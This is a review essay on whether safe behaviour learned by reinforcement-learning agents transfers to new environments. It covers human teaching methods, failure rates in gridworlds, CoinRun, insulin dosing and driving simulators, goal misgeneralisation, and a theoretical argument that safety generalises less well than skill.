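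Removing the bars confused the agent in four runs, even though the walls, goal and shortcut all stayed where they were. The researchers had also changed a setting for this test, which weakened the local part of the network, so the agent relied mostly on its view of the whole grid. They don't explain why they changed it. One possible reason is that the bars are sometimes in cells next to the agent, so removing them creates surroundings that the local part was not trained on. In that case, the local part would have been a handicap here, although it probably helped the agent in the new box grids.

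In a related test, Frye and Feige used a grid with a cell that sometimes stops the agent for the rest of the episode and a button that disables the cell. They gave the agent 50 queries' worth of teaching, and in 100 runs it never learned to press the button to avoid interruption. They ran this test in the training grid, so it isn't evidence of transfer.

### Tests with human teachers

The programmed teacher had an exact figure for how much reward its own safe policy could still collect from each state. It scored a clip by adding the reward earned during the clip to the reward still available afterwards, then comparing the total with the reward expected at the start. Frye and Feige cite evidence that people also judge behaviour against their expectations, but people can't do this calculation exactly. Faculty's *Parenting autonomous agents for AI Safety* (2019), a post by the company where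 both researchers worked, lists as open questions whether the method would scale to more complex environments and whether it uses human input efficiently enough to be practical.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the ten new grids, with either a programmed or a human teacher. The closest follow-up, *How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022), introduces a variant of PARENTING and compares it with the original in a modified version of the water gridworld. In the variant, the teacher also gives a reason for each preference by warning that an action is deadly. After a warning, the agent asks about other actions it could have taken, which helps it find the edge of the water sooner. With a programmed teacher, the original averaged 0.07 deaths and the variant 0.02, and both asked roughly 26 questions before acting.

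Eight people then taught the variant to a small mobile robot on a real board with the same layout. Training took about five minutes on average. When they did the same on a computer, the fastest participant needed 5.9 seconds per query. At that speed, cautious PARENTING's 49 queries would take about five minutes, compared with 4.4 hours for the Pong blocker, though Pong is a much harder environment.

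During these few minutes, however, the human supervises almost continuously. In the simulations, the agent took about 38 steps in total and asked before roughly 70% of them. The saving comes later, when the agent has stopped asking, but the researchers left transfer to future work and didn't test whether the saving would last if the robot moved to a second board. Their variant would probably have saved few questions on a board with a different layout, because it counts queries for each state of the board instead of for the four neighbouring cells, so every count would start at zero.

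Four years later, in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, the same group (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) wrote that methods in which a person oversees the agent as it learns "struggle with scaling and generalisation". They included both PARENTING and their own variant among these methods. They make this claim in their review of earlier work and give no experimental evidence for it, but the limits of the four-cell rule make it plausible.

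Their new method moves the teaching into a learned simulator. The method first learns from recordings how a racing car and its track behave. A person then drives in the simulator for a few minutes, leaving the road as often as they like, and afterwards compares pairs of clips and marks the unsafe ones. The method learns a reward function from these answers, and the car uses it to plan its driving. The environment generates a new track for every episode, so every test is on an unfamiliar one. After 500 queries, the car almost never drove onto the grass.

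The 500 answers took a little over an hour, at just under eight seconds per query. The researchers also made the recordings themselves, by driving 600 episodes from the keyboard. If each episode took 30 seconds, as the drives in the simulator did, the recordings took another five hours. Most of the human time therefore went into the recordings, which a count of queries leaves out.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested changes other than a new layout. The car coped with a wider road and with driving the track in the opposite direction. When they narrowed the road, the version that had learned from safety warnings still tried to stay on it, even when the car barely fitted. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass made little difference, but changing both led to much worse driving, probably because the car had learned to stay on grey and avoid green. Kazantzidis and colleagues give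 no numbers for most of these results.

New kinds of danger required more teaching. The researchers used 1,000 queries for a track with potholes. They used 1,500 when the track also had other cars, partly because the simulator's mistakes made more of the clips unusable. They also needed another 200 recordings for this version. However, a car that had learned about potholes and traffic drove well on an empty track, apart from a few time steps on the grass.

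In the same experiment, a teacher's mistakes did far more damage when they concerned unsafe clips. The researchers deliberately changed 60% of the answers about clips in which the car stayed on the road, and the car still kept off the grass almost completely. The car's driving held up to some extent when up to about 10% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong, but collapsed above 15%. Two people who labelled the same clips disagreed on only 2% of the unsafe ones, excluding any that either had skipped, though both knew the task well and a car on the grass is easy to see.

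## How often do agents that were safe in training fail in new environments?

Frye and Feige counted the answers their agents needed in ten new gridworlds, but didn't report the damage the agents did there. Other researchers have counted failures by training an agent until it behaves safely, switching learning off and putting it in environments it has never seen. Results vary widely. Agents in small gridworlds still die in a few percent of new grids. Seven of eight insulin-dosing algorithms met their safety targets on the patients they trained on and missed them on new patients. But simulated drivers trained on 10,000 traffic scenes collide almost as rarely in new scenes as in old ones.

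### Lava one step away

Kenton and colleagues use gridworlds with boards of five by five cells. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, enters the lava or has taken 50 steps. The agent sees the whole board in one version, while in a harder version called Reveal it uncovers the board through a three-by-three window as it moves.

The agent was a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate a Q-value for each action. The Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. During the test the agent always took the action with the highest Q-value, so on an unfamiliar board, overestimating the value of stepping into the lava could kill it even if all its other estimates were right.

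Kenton and colleagues trained agents on between one and 1,000 boards, for a million episodes each, and repeated everything with nine random seeds (runs that differ only in their random numbers). They compared the plain network with several modified versions. One was an ensemble of nine separately trained networks, which acts on the average of their Q-values. Averaging mostly removes an overestimate that occurs in only one network. On one new board, one of the nine networks acting alone would have walked left into the lava, but the ensemble avoided it.

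Another version used a blocker, a classifier trained to recognise fatal actions. Saunders and colleagues had needed a person to label dangerous actions, but here the labels came from an automatic record of which actions had killed the agent in training. During the test, the blocker stopped any action it rated more than 50% likely to be fatal, and the agent tried its next choice. If the blocker rejected every action, the episode ended. This labelling required no human time, but it is possible only where repeated deaths in training are acceptable.

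Kenton and colleagues found that the plain network still entered the lava on some new Reveal boards after performing almost perfectly on 1,000 training boards. Most of the modified versions, including the ensemble and the blocker, had fewer catastrophes, but none eliminated them. With more than 100 training boards, the agent with a blocker solved fewer new boards than the plain one, possibly because the blocker stopped too many harmless moves. They published these results as curves, with axes for new boards marked from 0 to 9% for catastrophes and from 25 to 75% for solved boards.

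Showing the agent the whole board helped it solve more new boards but made little difference to the catastrophe rate. This makes sense if the Reveal window is centred on the agent, because the agent could then already see any lava in the cell it was about to enter.

The agent had only one attempt at each new board, so a failure rate of a few percent means that it failed in a few percent of new environments. At a rate of 3%, a household robot would have an accident during its first chore in 30 of every 1,000 homes. Kenton and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 similar grids, but that result was for reward, not safety.

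### Lava at the end of a jump

Kenton and colleagues then tested agents in a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin and must avoid lava. They trained ensembles of five agents on 10 to 200 levels and tested them on 1,000 new ones. This time, averaging the agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes.

The researchers suspected that results differed between the gridworld and CoinRun because of when the fatal decision happens. In the gridworld, the agent decides to enter the lava and dies on the same step. In CoinRun, according to a 2019 blog post by their Oxford research group, OATML, a jump can take about five steps to land in the lava, and the agent cannot change course in mid-air. The agent must therefore avoid the mistake at take-off, when the safe choice depends on its speed and its distance from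 the lava. A rule such as "don't step onto red" transfers easily to a new board, but a rule about when to jump has to combine speed and distance correctly, and a new level presents new combinations of them.

Delay also weakens blockers, as Xu and colleagues found with their sliding puck.

A second possible reason, according to OATML, is that averaging can break up a plan. Suppose some agents would jump early and land on a ledge, while the others would take two more steps and clear the whole gap. Each plan is safe if the agent follows it throughout, but the average can favour the first plan on one step and the second on the next, which may produce a jump that neither group would have made. This matters less in the gridworld because the agent carries no momentum from one step to the next. The researchers didn't test the two explanations separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

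### A warning signal for calling a person

The ensemble was more useful as an alarm. Each of the five agents estimates the value of the current state, meaning the return it expects from there. Kenton and colleagues combined the mean μ of these estimates and their standard deviation σ into one number:

U = αμ + βσ

where α and β are weights that the designer chooses. A low mean indicates that the agents expect to do badly, and a high standard deviation indicates that they disagree, as they often do in unfamiliar states. If a high U is to mean danger, α has to be negative and β positive. With α = −1 and β = 1, for example, a state with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores −0.75. A state with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 scores −0.1, so it is the more alarming of the two. The agent calls a person whenever U passes a threshold.

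Lowering the threshold catches more catastrophes but also causes more false alarms. The researchers therefore compared the two rates over all possible thresholds to measure how well U predicted a catastrophe within one step or within ten. Adding the disagreement σ clearly improved one-step predictions for agents trained on only 10 levels. It helped less for agents trained on 200 levels, and less for ten-step predictions, which were also worse overall than one-step predictions.

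A warning one step ahead comes too late for a bad jump, because the agent is already in the air and a person who takes over the controls can't change how it lands. A warning ten steps ahead would leave time to act, but the signal was weaker at that range. OATML sees this drop in accuracy as support for the idea that CoinRun is hard because its dangers are delayed. The support is weak, since almost anything is easier to predict one step ahead than ten.

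False alarms are another problem because catastrophes are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that one step in 500 is dangerous, and that the alarm catches 90% of dangerous steps but also goes off on 5% of harmless ones. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 18 of the 20 dangerous steps and call the person about 500 times when there was no danger.

### One patient for training and nine for testing

Kwon and colleagues changed the dynamics of the environment, whereas the grids and CoinRun changed only the layout. Their simulator contains 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults) whose bodies respond differently to food and insulin. It can simulate each patient with type 1 diabetes and an insulin pump, type 2 and a pump, or type 2 and no pump. For every combination of age group and treatment, the researchers trained an agent on one patient and tested it on the other nine in the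 age group. They ran each of eight algorithms with three random seeds.

The agent recommends insulin doses and meals. Time in range is the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index gives more weight to dangerous readings. For a glucose reading G it is

r = 10 f(G)², with f(G) = 1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)

and the researchers average r over time. The index is zero at about 112 mg/dL and roughly 7.7 at both 70 and 180. It reaches about 22 at both 50 and 250, so a drop of 62 mg/dL counts as much as a rise of 138. This reflects how quickly low blood sugar becomes dangerous.

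All eight algorithms limit a cost during training, but in different ways. For example, PPO-Lag penalises cost with an adjustable weight, while CPO restricts each update so that the estimated cost stays within the limit. The targets were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
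|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

On average, the first seven algorithms met both targets on the training patients and missed both on the new ones. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. A drop of 10 points means about two and a half more hours a day with blood sugar too high or too low.

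PCPO is the exception, with no safety gap at all, because it controlled blood sugar badly in everyone.

How an algorithm enforced the cost limit mattered less than whether the patient was new. The best and worst of the other seven algorithms were 6.6 points apart on the training patients and 3.6 points apart on the new ones.

### What a single training patient can show

Training on one patient is a severe test. Kwon and colleagues chose it because data on individual patients are scarce, and because it shows what an agent can learn from limited experience. It corresponds to training on a single board in Kenton and colleagues' work. Because Kwon and colleagues didn't vary the number of patients, we can't tell from their result how large the gap would be after training on five or fifty.

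Training on more patients would probably help, but perhaps less than training on more boards helps in a gridworld, where the agent can see the lava. The insulin agent receives 14 numbers at each step, such as the current glucose reading, its trend and the insulin still active, but none of them directly gives the patient's sensitivity to insulin. Two patients can therefore give the agent the same 14 numbers and need different doses. An agent without a longer memory could learn from many patients to be cautious with all of them, but it would struggle to tell which one it was treating.

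The length of the test can't explain the gap. The agents trained on single days and the test lasted seven, but the figures for the training patients also cover seven days. It could be that the training patients were easier to treat. There were only three, one per age group, and the researchers report no agents trained on the other patients for comparison.

The averages also don't show how the harm is distributed. A drop of 10 points could mean that every new patient did slightly worse, or that most did well and one or two did terribly. For a doctor these are very different results, and the second would be harder to detect in a small trial.

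### A shield that forecasts blood sugar

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that checks the trained agent's recommendations without retraining it. At each step the shield takes the insulin doses that the agent favours most, pairs each with every possible meal size and forecasts blood glucose for each pair. The forecasts were tested up to two hours ahead. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield makes that action less likely:

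π_shielded(a) ∝ π(a) × e^M(a)

where M(a) is zero for a safe action and −5, −10 or −15 for an unsafe one, depending on the algorithm. Suppose the agent gives a dangerous dose a probability of 0.9 and a safe one 0.1. A penalty of −5 lowers the dangerous dose to about 6%, and a penalty of −15 lowers it to about three in a million. The shield therefore discourages dangerous actions without strictly forbidding them.

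The forecaster adapts to the patient by fitting a weighted mixture of several learned patterns of glucose change to their recent readings. This gives it information that the agent's policy lacks, because a patient's response to earlier doses indicates how sensitive they are. Until there is enough history, the shield relies on fixed rules.

The shield's limit of 80 mg/dL is 10 mg/dL above the threshold for low blood glucose. If the forecast has probability 1 − α of being no more than 10 mg/dL too high, a dose that passes the check keeps the patient above 70 mg/dL over the forecast period with at least that probability. This margin is a little over twice the typical forecast error of about 4.4 mg/dL. But the guarantee holds only if the forecasts are as reliable for the new patient as the formula assumes. The forecaster, rather than the policy, must now generalise to new patients, though it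 can compare its forecasts with new readings every few minutes.

With the shield, time in range for type 2 patients with a pump rose by 13.5 points under CPO and 14.2 under PPO-Lag. The average gain across all eight algorithms was 7.8 points in this group and about 4.5 in each of the other two. Of the 24 combinations of algorithm and treatment, two met both safety targets without the shield and 14 met them with it. One of the 14, CRPO in type 2 patients without a pump, is doubtful. It gained 11.8 points, but the reported spread across seeds is exactly zero, which suggests that the figure comes from a single run.

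These results also make it less likely that the new patients were too hard to treat. With the shield, CPO reached 95% time in range for type 2 patients with a pump, which is higher than any algorithm's overall average on the training patients. This comparison is rough because the unshielded averages behind the two sets of results differ by up to three points.

The shield helped the worst agent, PCPO, least, because it can only reweight the actions an agent proposes, and few of PCPO's were worth choosing. With the shield, CUP and PCPO even lost a fraction of a point in type 1 patients. In type 2 patients without a pump, time in range rose slightly for three algorithms, but blood sugar swung more widely, which carries its own risks. The shield also switches off its forecasts between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small measurement errors there made it recommend carbohydrates repeatedly. It therefore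 relies on the agent in this range, although the patient is already close to danger.

A simpler shield based on the fixed rules of commercial insulin pumps was often worse than no shield. It forced a large dose when glucose was very high, which could push glucose too low, and then it forced a meal, which raised glucose again. Kwon and colleagues warn that their own shield could also fail, for instance after an unreported meal or during acute stress.

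### Training in more environments

Simulated driving offers the best recent evidence on whether training in more environments closes the gap between performance in familiar and new ones. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a driverless car company. In each nine-second scene, the agents have to reach a goal without colliding or leaving the road. Agents trained on 10,000 or more scenes showed no significant difference in performance between training scenes and new ones. Collision rates were 0.38% in training scenes and 0.44% in new ones, and the rates of leaving the road were 0.26% and 0.31%.

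This result is much better than those from the gridworld or the diabetes simulator, but Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that their agents still crash about once every 30 minutes, far more often than people do. The rates are percentages of cars, not scenes, and a scene can contain dozens of cars, some of which only have to stay where they are. About 9% of the new scenes contained at least one car that collided, left the road or missed its goal.

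*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) found that collisions declined slowly as agents trained on more driving scenarios. Agents caused collisions in 25.2% of tests against recordings of human drivers after training on 10 scenarios, and in 2% after training on 50,000. On average, each tenfold increase in scenarios roughly halved the collision rate. If that trend continued, reaching 0.2% would take around 100 million scenarios. A second version of the agent, which also learned from 30 minutes of human driving, reached 0.7% with 50,000 scenarios.

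An agent can also be unsafe even when it performs about as well in new environments as in training. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the performance gap between training and new scenes mostly disappears beyond 20,000 training scenes. But one of its models, trained on 80,000 scenes to imitate recorded drivers, still had a vehicle collision rate of 7.6% on its training scenes.

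Supposedly new test scenarios sometimes repeat training scenarios. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested agents in MetaDrive on scenarios numbered 10000 to 10049, and states that these map back into the training pool. Tetteh and Fleming had found this kind of fault in the same simulator and changed the setting. After the change, they still measured catastrophe rates of 30% for a standard algorithm and 35% for their own method in light traffic. Their scenario numbers lie in the same range, so these rates measure performance in new scenarios only if the correction worked.

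Training on 10,000 scenes still leaves some situations uncovered. Cornelisse and colleagues took 13 scenes that their agents had handled perfectly and moved the goals behind the cars, which is rare in the recordings. Only 53.5% of the cars then reached their goals, 10% collided and 6.7% left the road. After 15 minutes of further training on these 13 scenes, all the cars reached their goals, but the researchers didn't test the retrained agents on other scenes of this kind.

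Other drivers can be unfamiliar too. Many of these agents train by self-play, with copies of the same agent driving all the cars, so they learn to expect traffic that behaves as they do. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested such agents against cars that followed a standard rule-based traffic model. The agents caused about ten times as many collisions as they did among copies of themselves, and training for up to 100 billion steps brought no steady improvement. The study suggests instead varying what the cars are rewarded for during training, so that the agent meets many styles of driving.

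## Why can safety transfer less well than skill?

An agent that moves to a new environment can remain skilled but stop behaving safely. One explanation is that several rules fit everything that happened in training, so training did not determine which one the agent learned. The other is that safe behaviour may depend on the task in a more complicated way than successful behaviour does, so examples of safe behaviour in some tasks are a poorer guide to others. Many experiments support the first explanation. The second comes from a May 2026 paper and has narrower evidence.

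### A coin that never moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, the platform game that Kenton and colleagues had used in a simplified form. The coin gave the only reward, and the agents learned to reach it reliably in training levels where it was always at the far right, next to the end wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

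The goals "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward in the training levels, so the reward did not favour learning either one. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

The researchers also made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right. Yet its estimates of future reward peaked at the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so the part of the agent that estimated reward had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chose actions.

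Measuring only how often the agent collected the coin could have hidden the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an unplanned case. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, a partner often showed it the right order, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and kept collecting penalties, even though it received its past rewards as an input. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

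When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent lost skill and got stuck near the top of the map, which did much less damage. An agent that keeps its skill but has learned the wrong rule can do more damage than one that no longer functions.

### Two rules that fit the same lessons

A safety lesson can be ambiguous in the same way. If lava always fills the bottom left corner of the training grids, "avoid the corner" and "avoid the lava tile" forbid the same steps. A person who blocks the agent's dangerous moves therefore gives the same corrections whichever rule the agent is learning, and more corrections on these grids won't distinguish the two rules. The rules forbid different steps only when the map changes, and by then the person may no longer be supervising the agent.

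In a small example from *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent learned to avoid lava and reach a goal in one fixed grid, but got stuck when the goal or the lava was moved. Its policy was a decision tree, which people can read, so the flaw was visible before the test. The study calls this goal misgeneralisation. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, though, an agent that gets stuck has lost its skill, as one would expect after training in a single grid.

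Safety lessons are probably more prone to ambiguity than other lessons. An agent that can't get round obstacles fails in almost every level, so training keeps correcting it. A rule about danger matters only near the danger, and most episodes may contain little evidence about the rule. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce robust skill and a substitute goal that fits the training environments. A robot maker could easily meet both conditions by training a robot in several hundred rooms where the furniture varies but the hob is always in the same corner.

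An agent's growing skill can also expose a wrong rule it has learned. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent that never stops learning earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" fitted its experience equally well. Its record at this stage would have looked harmless, because it lacked the skill to do harm. Once it was good at chopping, it cut down all the trees in most copies of the environment and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. In runs where the trees could not recover from zero, the loss was permanent.

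An agent can also stay cautious after the danger has passed. Shah and colleagues trained another agent in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always nearby and collecting shields made sense. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps, which included time without monsters, didn't make this mistake.

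Demonstrations leave similar gaps. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) infer safety rules by looking for rewarding behaviour that an expert could have chosen but didn't. With demonstrations of only one task, this method tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. For example, someone making toast neither breaks plates nor opens the dishwasher, so the method could forbid both. Demonstrations of several tasks narrow the rule, because someone clearing the table opens the dishwasher but still breaks no plates.

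The method assumes that the dynamics and the safety rule are the same in every task, and that the reward for each task is known. Kim and colleagues also give a very demanding condition under which the demonstrations identify the rule exactly. It requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 100 for a grid with 25 cells and four moves. Each expert must also have given up some reward to obey the rule, so demonstrations by people who had nothing to gain from breaking plates are little help in learning not to break them.

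### Which variety helps

More training environments don't help if they all share the same ambiguity. The agent in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 levels and still ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how many "distinguishing" levels an agent needs. In such a level, an agent could pursue the substitute goal perfectly and still do badly at the intended one. In one of the paper's gridworlds, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, and the distinguishing levels are mostly those with the cheese elsewhere.

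Ordinary training optimises the average score, so rare distinguishing levels have little influence on it. If one level in 1,000 is distinguishing and the mouse can lose at most one point there, running to the corner every time lowers its average score by at most 0.001 points. Training usually stops with the average further below the optimum than that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal policy can then pursue the wrong goal wherever the two goals differ. In their experiments with randomly drawn levels, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in two gridworlds and about 1% in a third.

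Their alternative chooses levels by regret, the best return anyone could get in a level minus the return the agent gets. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret, so it practises that level more often. The researchers prove that a policy with nearly the smallest possible worst-case regret remains nearly optimal for the intended goal under any mixture of the available levels. Every regret-based method they tried learned the right goal in the cheese gridworld when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method still worked in all three gridworlds when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but it needed a program that calculated the best possible return for each level. When it had to estimate that return from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than random sampling in the most complex gridworld.

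This could reduce supervision, since a person would judge a few revealing situations instead of thousands of ordinary ones. But the levels with the highest regret will often be the ones where the agent has accidents, so the search has to run in a simulator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in these rare levels and that the agent can train in them. If the maker's simulator can't move the hob, no method of choosing levels will expose the wrong rule. Shah and colleagues see this as the core difficulty, because some features stay fixed during training without anyone realising that they matter.

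A language model may help people notice when training leaves an agent's goal ambiguous. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, described a maze task to GPT-4 Turbo and showed it recordings of an agent whose cheese was always in or near the upper right corner. In 80% of queries, the model identified that the training did not distinguish the cheese from its location. The researchers then recorded the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, had the model compare 1,800 pairs of recordings, and used its preferences as the reward for further training in the original mazes. A person would have needed four hours to make these comparisons at eight seconds each, the rate in Kazantzidis and colleagues' driving study.

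The agent then did better in seven of ten versions of the task and equally well in three. It gained nothing when the cheese was always exactly in the corner during training. The new reward could distinguish the two goals, but the agent still had to learn from it in mazes where both goals led to the same place.

Designers would also benefit from knowing in advance which rule an agent is likely to pick. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape, then offered them 276 pairs of objects, almost all of them new combinations. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. But Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar maze,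 where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Designers therefore can't rely on a general preference for either feature.

Brown and Young trained many of their agents on one goal and then another, and the first goal still influenced behaviour after the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, agents learned much less about what was new in the second. Brown and Young didn't test whether prohibitions work the same way. If they do, agents could learn little from a safety lesson added after months of task training wherever an older habit already earns the reward.

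### A safe teacher and an unsafe one

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safety would remain harder to transfer than skill even if an agent had learned it perfectly on every training task. A drone that ignores obstacles flies more or less straight to its target, so moving the target ten centimetres shifts the path only slightly. If a forbidden block is in the way, the drone has to pass it on the left or the right, and moving the target ten centimetres may change which side is better. A drone that has learned to pass on the left for one target and on the right for another could fail badly on a target between them.

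To test this, the researchers trained pairs of students to imitate two teachers, one that does the task safely and one that ignores safety. In the first experiment, the teachers fly a simulated quadcopter to a target in two seconds. One safe teacher avoids 25 forbidden cubes, and another prepares for the worst gusts, with a force of up to a fifth of the quadcopter's weight. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and then attempted ten new ones, with the cubes in the same places.

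In the second experiment, the teacher is GPT-5.2, which fills in customer records through a web browser, with or without safety rules in its instructions. For example, the rules require it to warn the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number that doesn't have ten digits. The student is a much smaller language model, LLaMA-3.2 with a billion parameters. It is trained on the teacher's actions in 24 kinds of task, without being given the rules, and tested on six other kinds.

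| Student of | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, unsafe teacher | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter, teacher that avoids cubes | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter, teacher that withstands gusts | 0.7 | 194.2 |
| Language model, unsafe teacher | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Language model, safe teacher | 16.5% | 25.9% |

The quadcopter figures are squared differences between the student's action and the teacher's, relative to the size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. On new targets, the unsafe teacher's student was typically off by about 5%, and the safe teachers' students by 12% and 14%. On familiar targets, all three were off by less than 1%. The language-model figures are the share of actions that didn't match the teacher's exactly. Students of safe and unsafe teachers did about equally well on familiar tasks, so poorer learning alone doesn't explain the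 gap on new ones.

### How sharply the right behaviour changes

Slutzky and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant to measure how sharply the right behaviour changes with the task. It is the largest value, over all pairs of tasks, of the difference between the right behaviours divided by the difference between the tasks. When it is high, knowing the right behaviour for one task may be little use for a similar one.

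They prove a result for a simple kind of system, in which the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ

where x is the state, u the agent's action and w a disturbance. The reward at each step is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu. The matrix Q is the task, since it determines which deviations from zero are costly, and R sets the cost of acting. For each Q, K_unsafe(Q) is the best controller when disturbances are random, and K_safe(Q) is the best one against the worst disturbances of limited total size. Theorem 1 compares their Lipschitz constants:

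Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

The norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a state, so it limits how much of a deviation remains after one step if the agent does nothing. The alignment factor α, which is at most 1, is high when one direction of the state is close to being the slowest to settle, the easiest to influence and the one that takes the least effort to correct.

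The theorem needs three assumptions. First, the system must settle quickly enough on its own, which puts an upper limit on ‖A‖. Second, the matrices A, B and D must be symmetric and commute with each other and with R, so that the system splits into independent one-dimensional parts. Third, at least one of the best-aligned directions must have some dynamics of its own and be subject to disturbance.

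With ‖B‖, ‖R⁻¹‖ and α all equal to 1, the factor in front of Lip(K_unsafe) is 1/(6‖A‖). For ‖A‖ = 0.1 it is about 1.7, so the safe controller changes at least 1.7 times as sharply with the task as the unsafe one. For ‖A‖ = 0.25 it is 0.67, so the safe controller could be the less sensitive of the two. The factor exceeds 1 only when ‖A‖ is below one sixth, so in this example the theorem proves a difference only for systems that, without control, lose more than five sixths of any deviation at every step. Cars and quadcopters do not behave anything like this. Poor alignment weakens the result further. With α = 0.5 and ‖A‖ = 0.1, the factor drops to 0.2.

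In simulations, Slutzky and colleagues estimated both constants for random systems that violated the theorem's assumptions, with ‖A‖ as high as 0.7, and the safe one was consistently larger. They also trained networks on 64,000 tasks to predict the right controller directly from the task. On the same scale as the quadcopter errors, the network for safe controllers had an error of 1.2 on training tasks and 1,266 on new ones. The network for unsafe controllers had errors of 13 and 14. This is the clearest evidence for their explanation, because the safe network fit its training tasks better than the unsafe one did and had a great many of them.

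### What the errors measure

None of these figures measures how often accidents happen. A quadcopter whose actions are 5% off could hit the corner of a cube, while one whose actions are 12% off might still miss every cube.

For the language model, part of the gap may come from how errors were counted. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions and the unsafe one 2,349, so about 12% of the safe teacher's actions were extra, presumably mostly warnings to the user. Only exact matches counted, so a student that gave the right warning in slightly different words scored an error. New tasks involve different fields and records, so this could easily happen often enough to explain much of the nine-point difference. Slutzky and colleagues had programs that check whether an agent broke a safety rule, but they based their comparison on imitation errors.

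The Lipschitz constant is also only a proxy for difficulty. It measures how steep a function is at its steepest point, and a function can be steep in one small region and nearly flat elsewhere. The researchers rely on earlier theory to connect the constant with generalisation, and their experiments support the connection for the systems they tried. But all their students learned by imitation. Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover agents that learn from their own mistakes or from a person's interventions, which provide a different kind of information.

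The argument is also about new tasks, but most of the failures in earlier experiments came from other changes. In Kenton and colleagues' gridworlds, the layout changed while the task stayed the same, and in Kwon and colleagues' diabetes simulator, the patient changed. Slutzky and colleagues nevertheless cite both as evidence that safety transfers poorly across tasks.

### When one rule is enough

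Some safety rules are simple and don't change with the task. An agent should avoid stepping into adjacent lava wherever the goal is, and the part of the PARENTING network that takes only neighbouring cells as input can apply this rule anywhere. In Kenton and colleagues' gridworlds, safety even transferred better than skill, since agents died on a few percent of new boards but failed to solve far more of them.

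A designer can also build a safety constraint into the method. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trained groups of three agents among three obstacles, or six in three-dimensional environments, and then added more agents and obstacles without enlarging the map. The method with the built-in constraint stayed safe as the number of agents grew, unlike the comparison methods, and its success rate rose in most cases.

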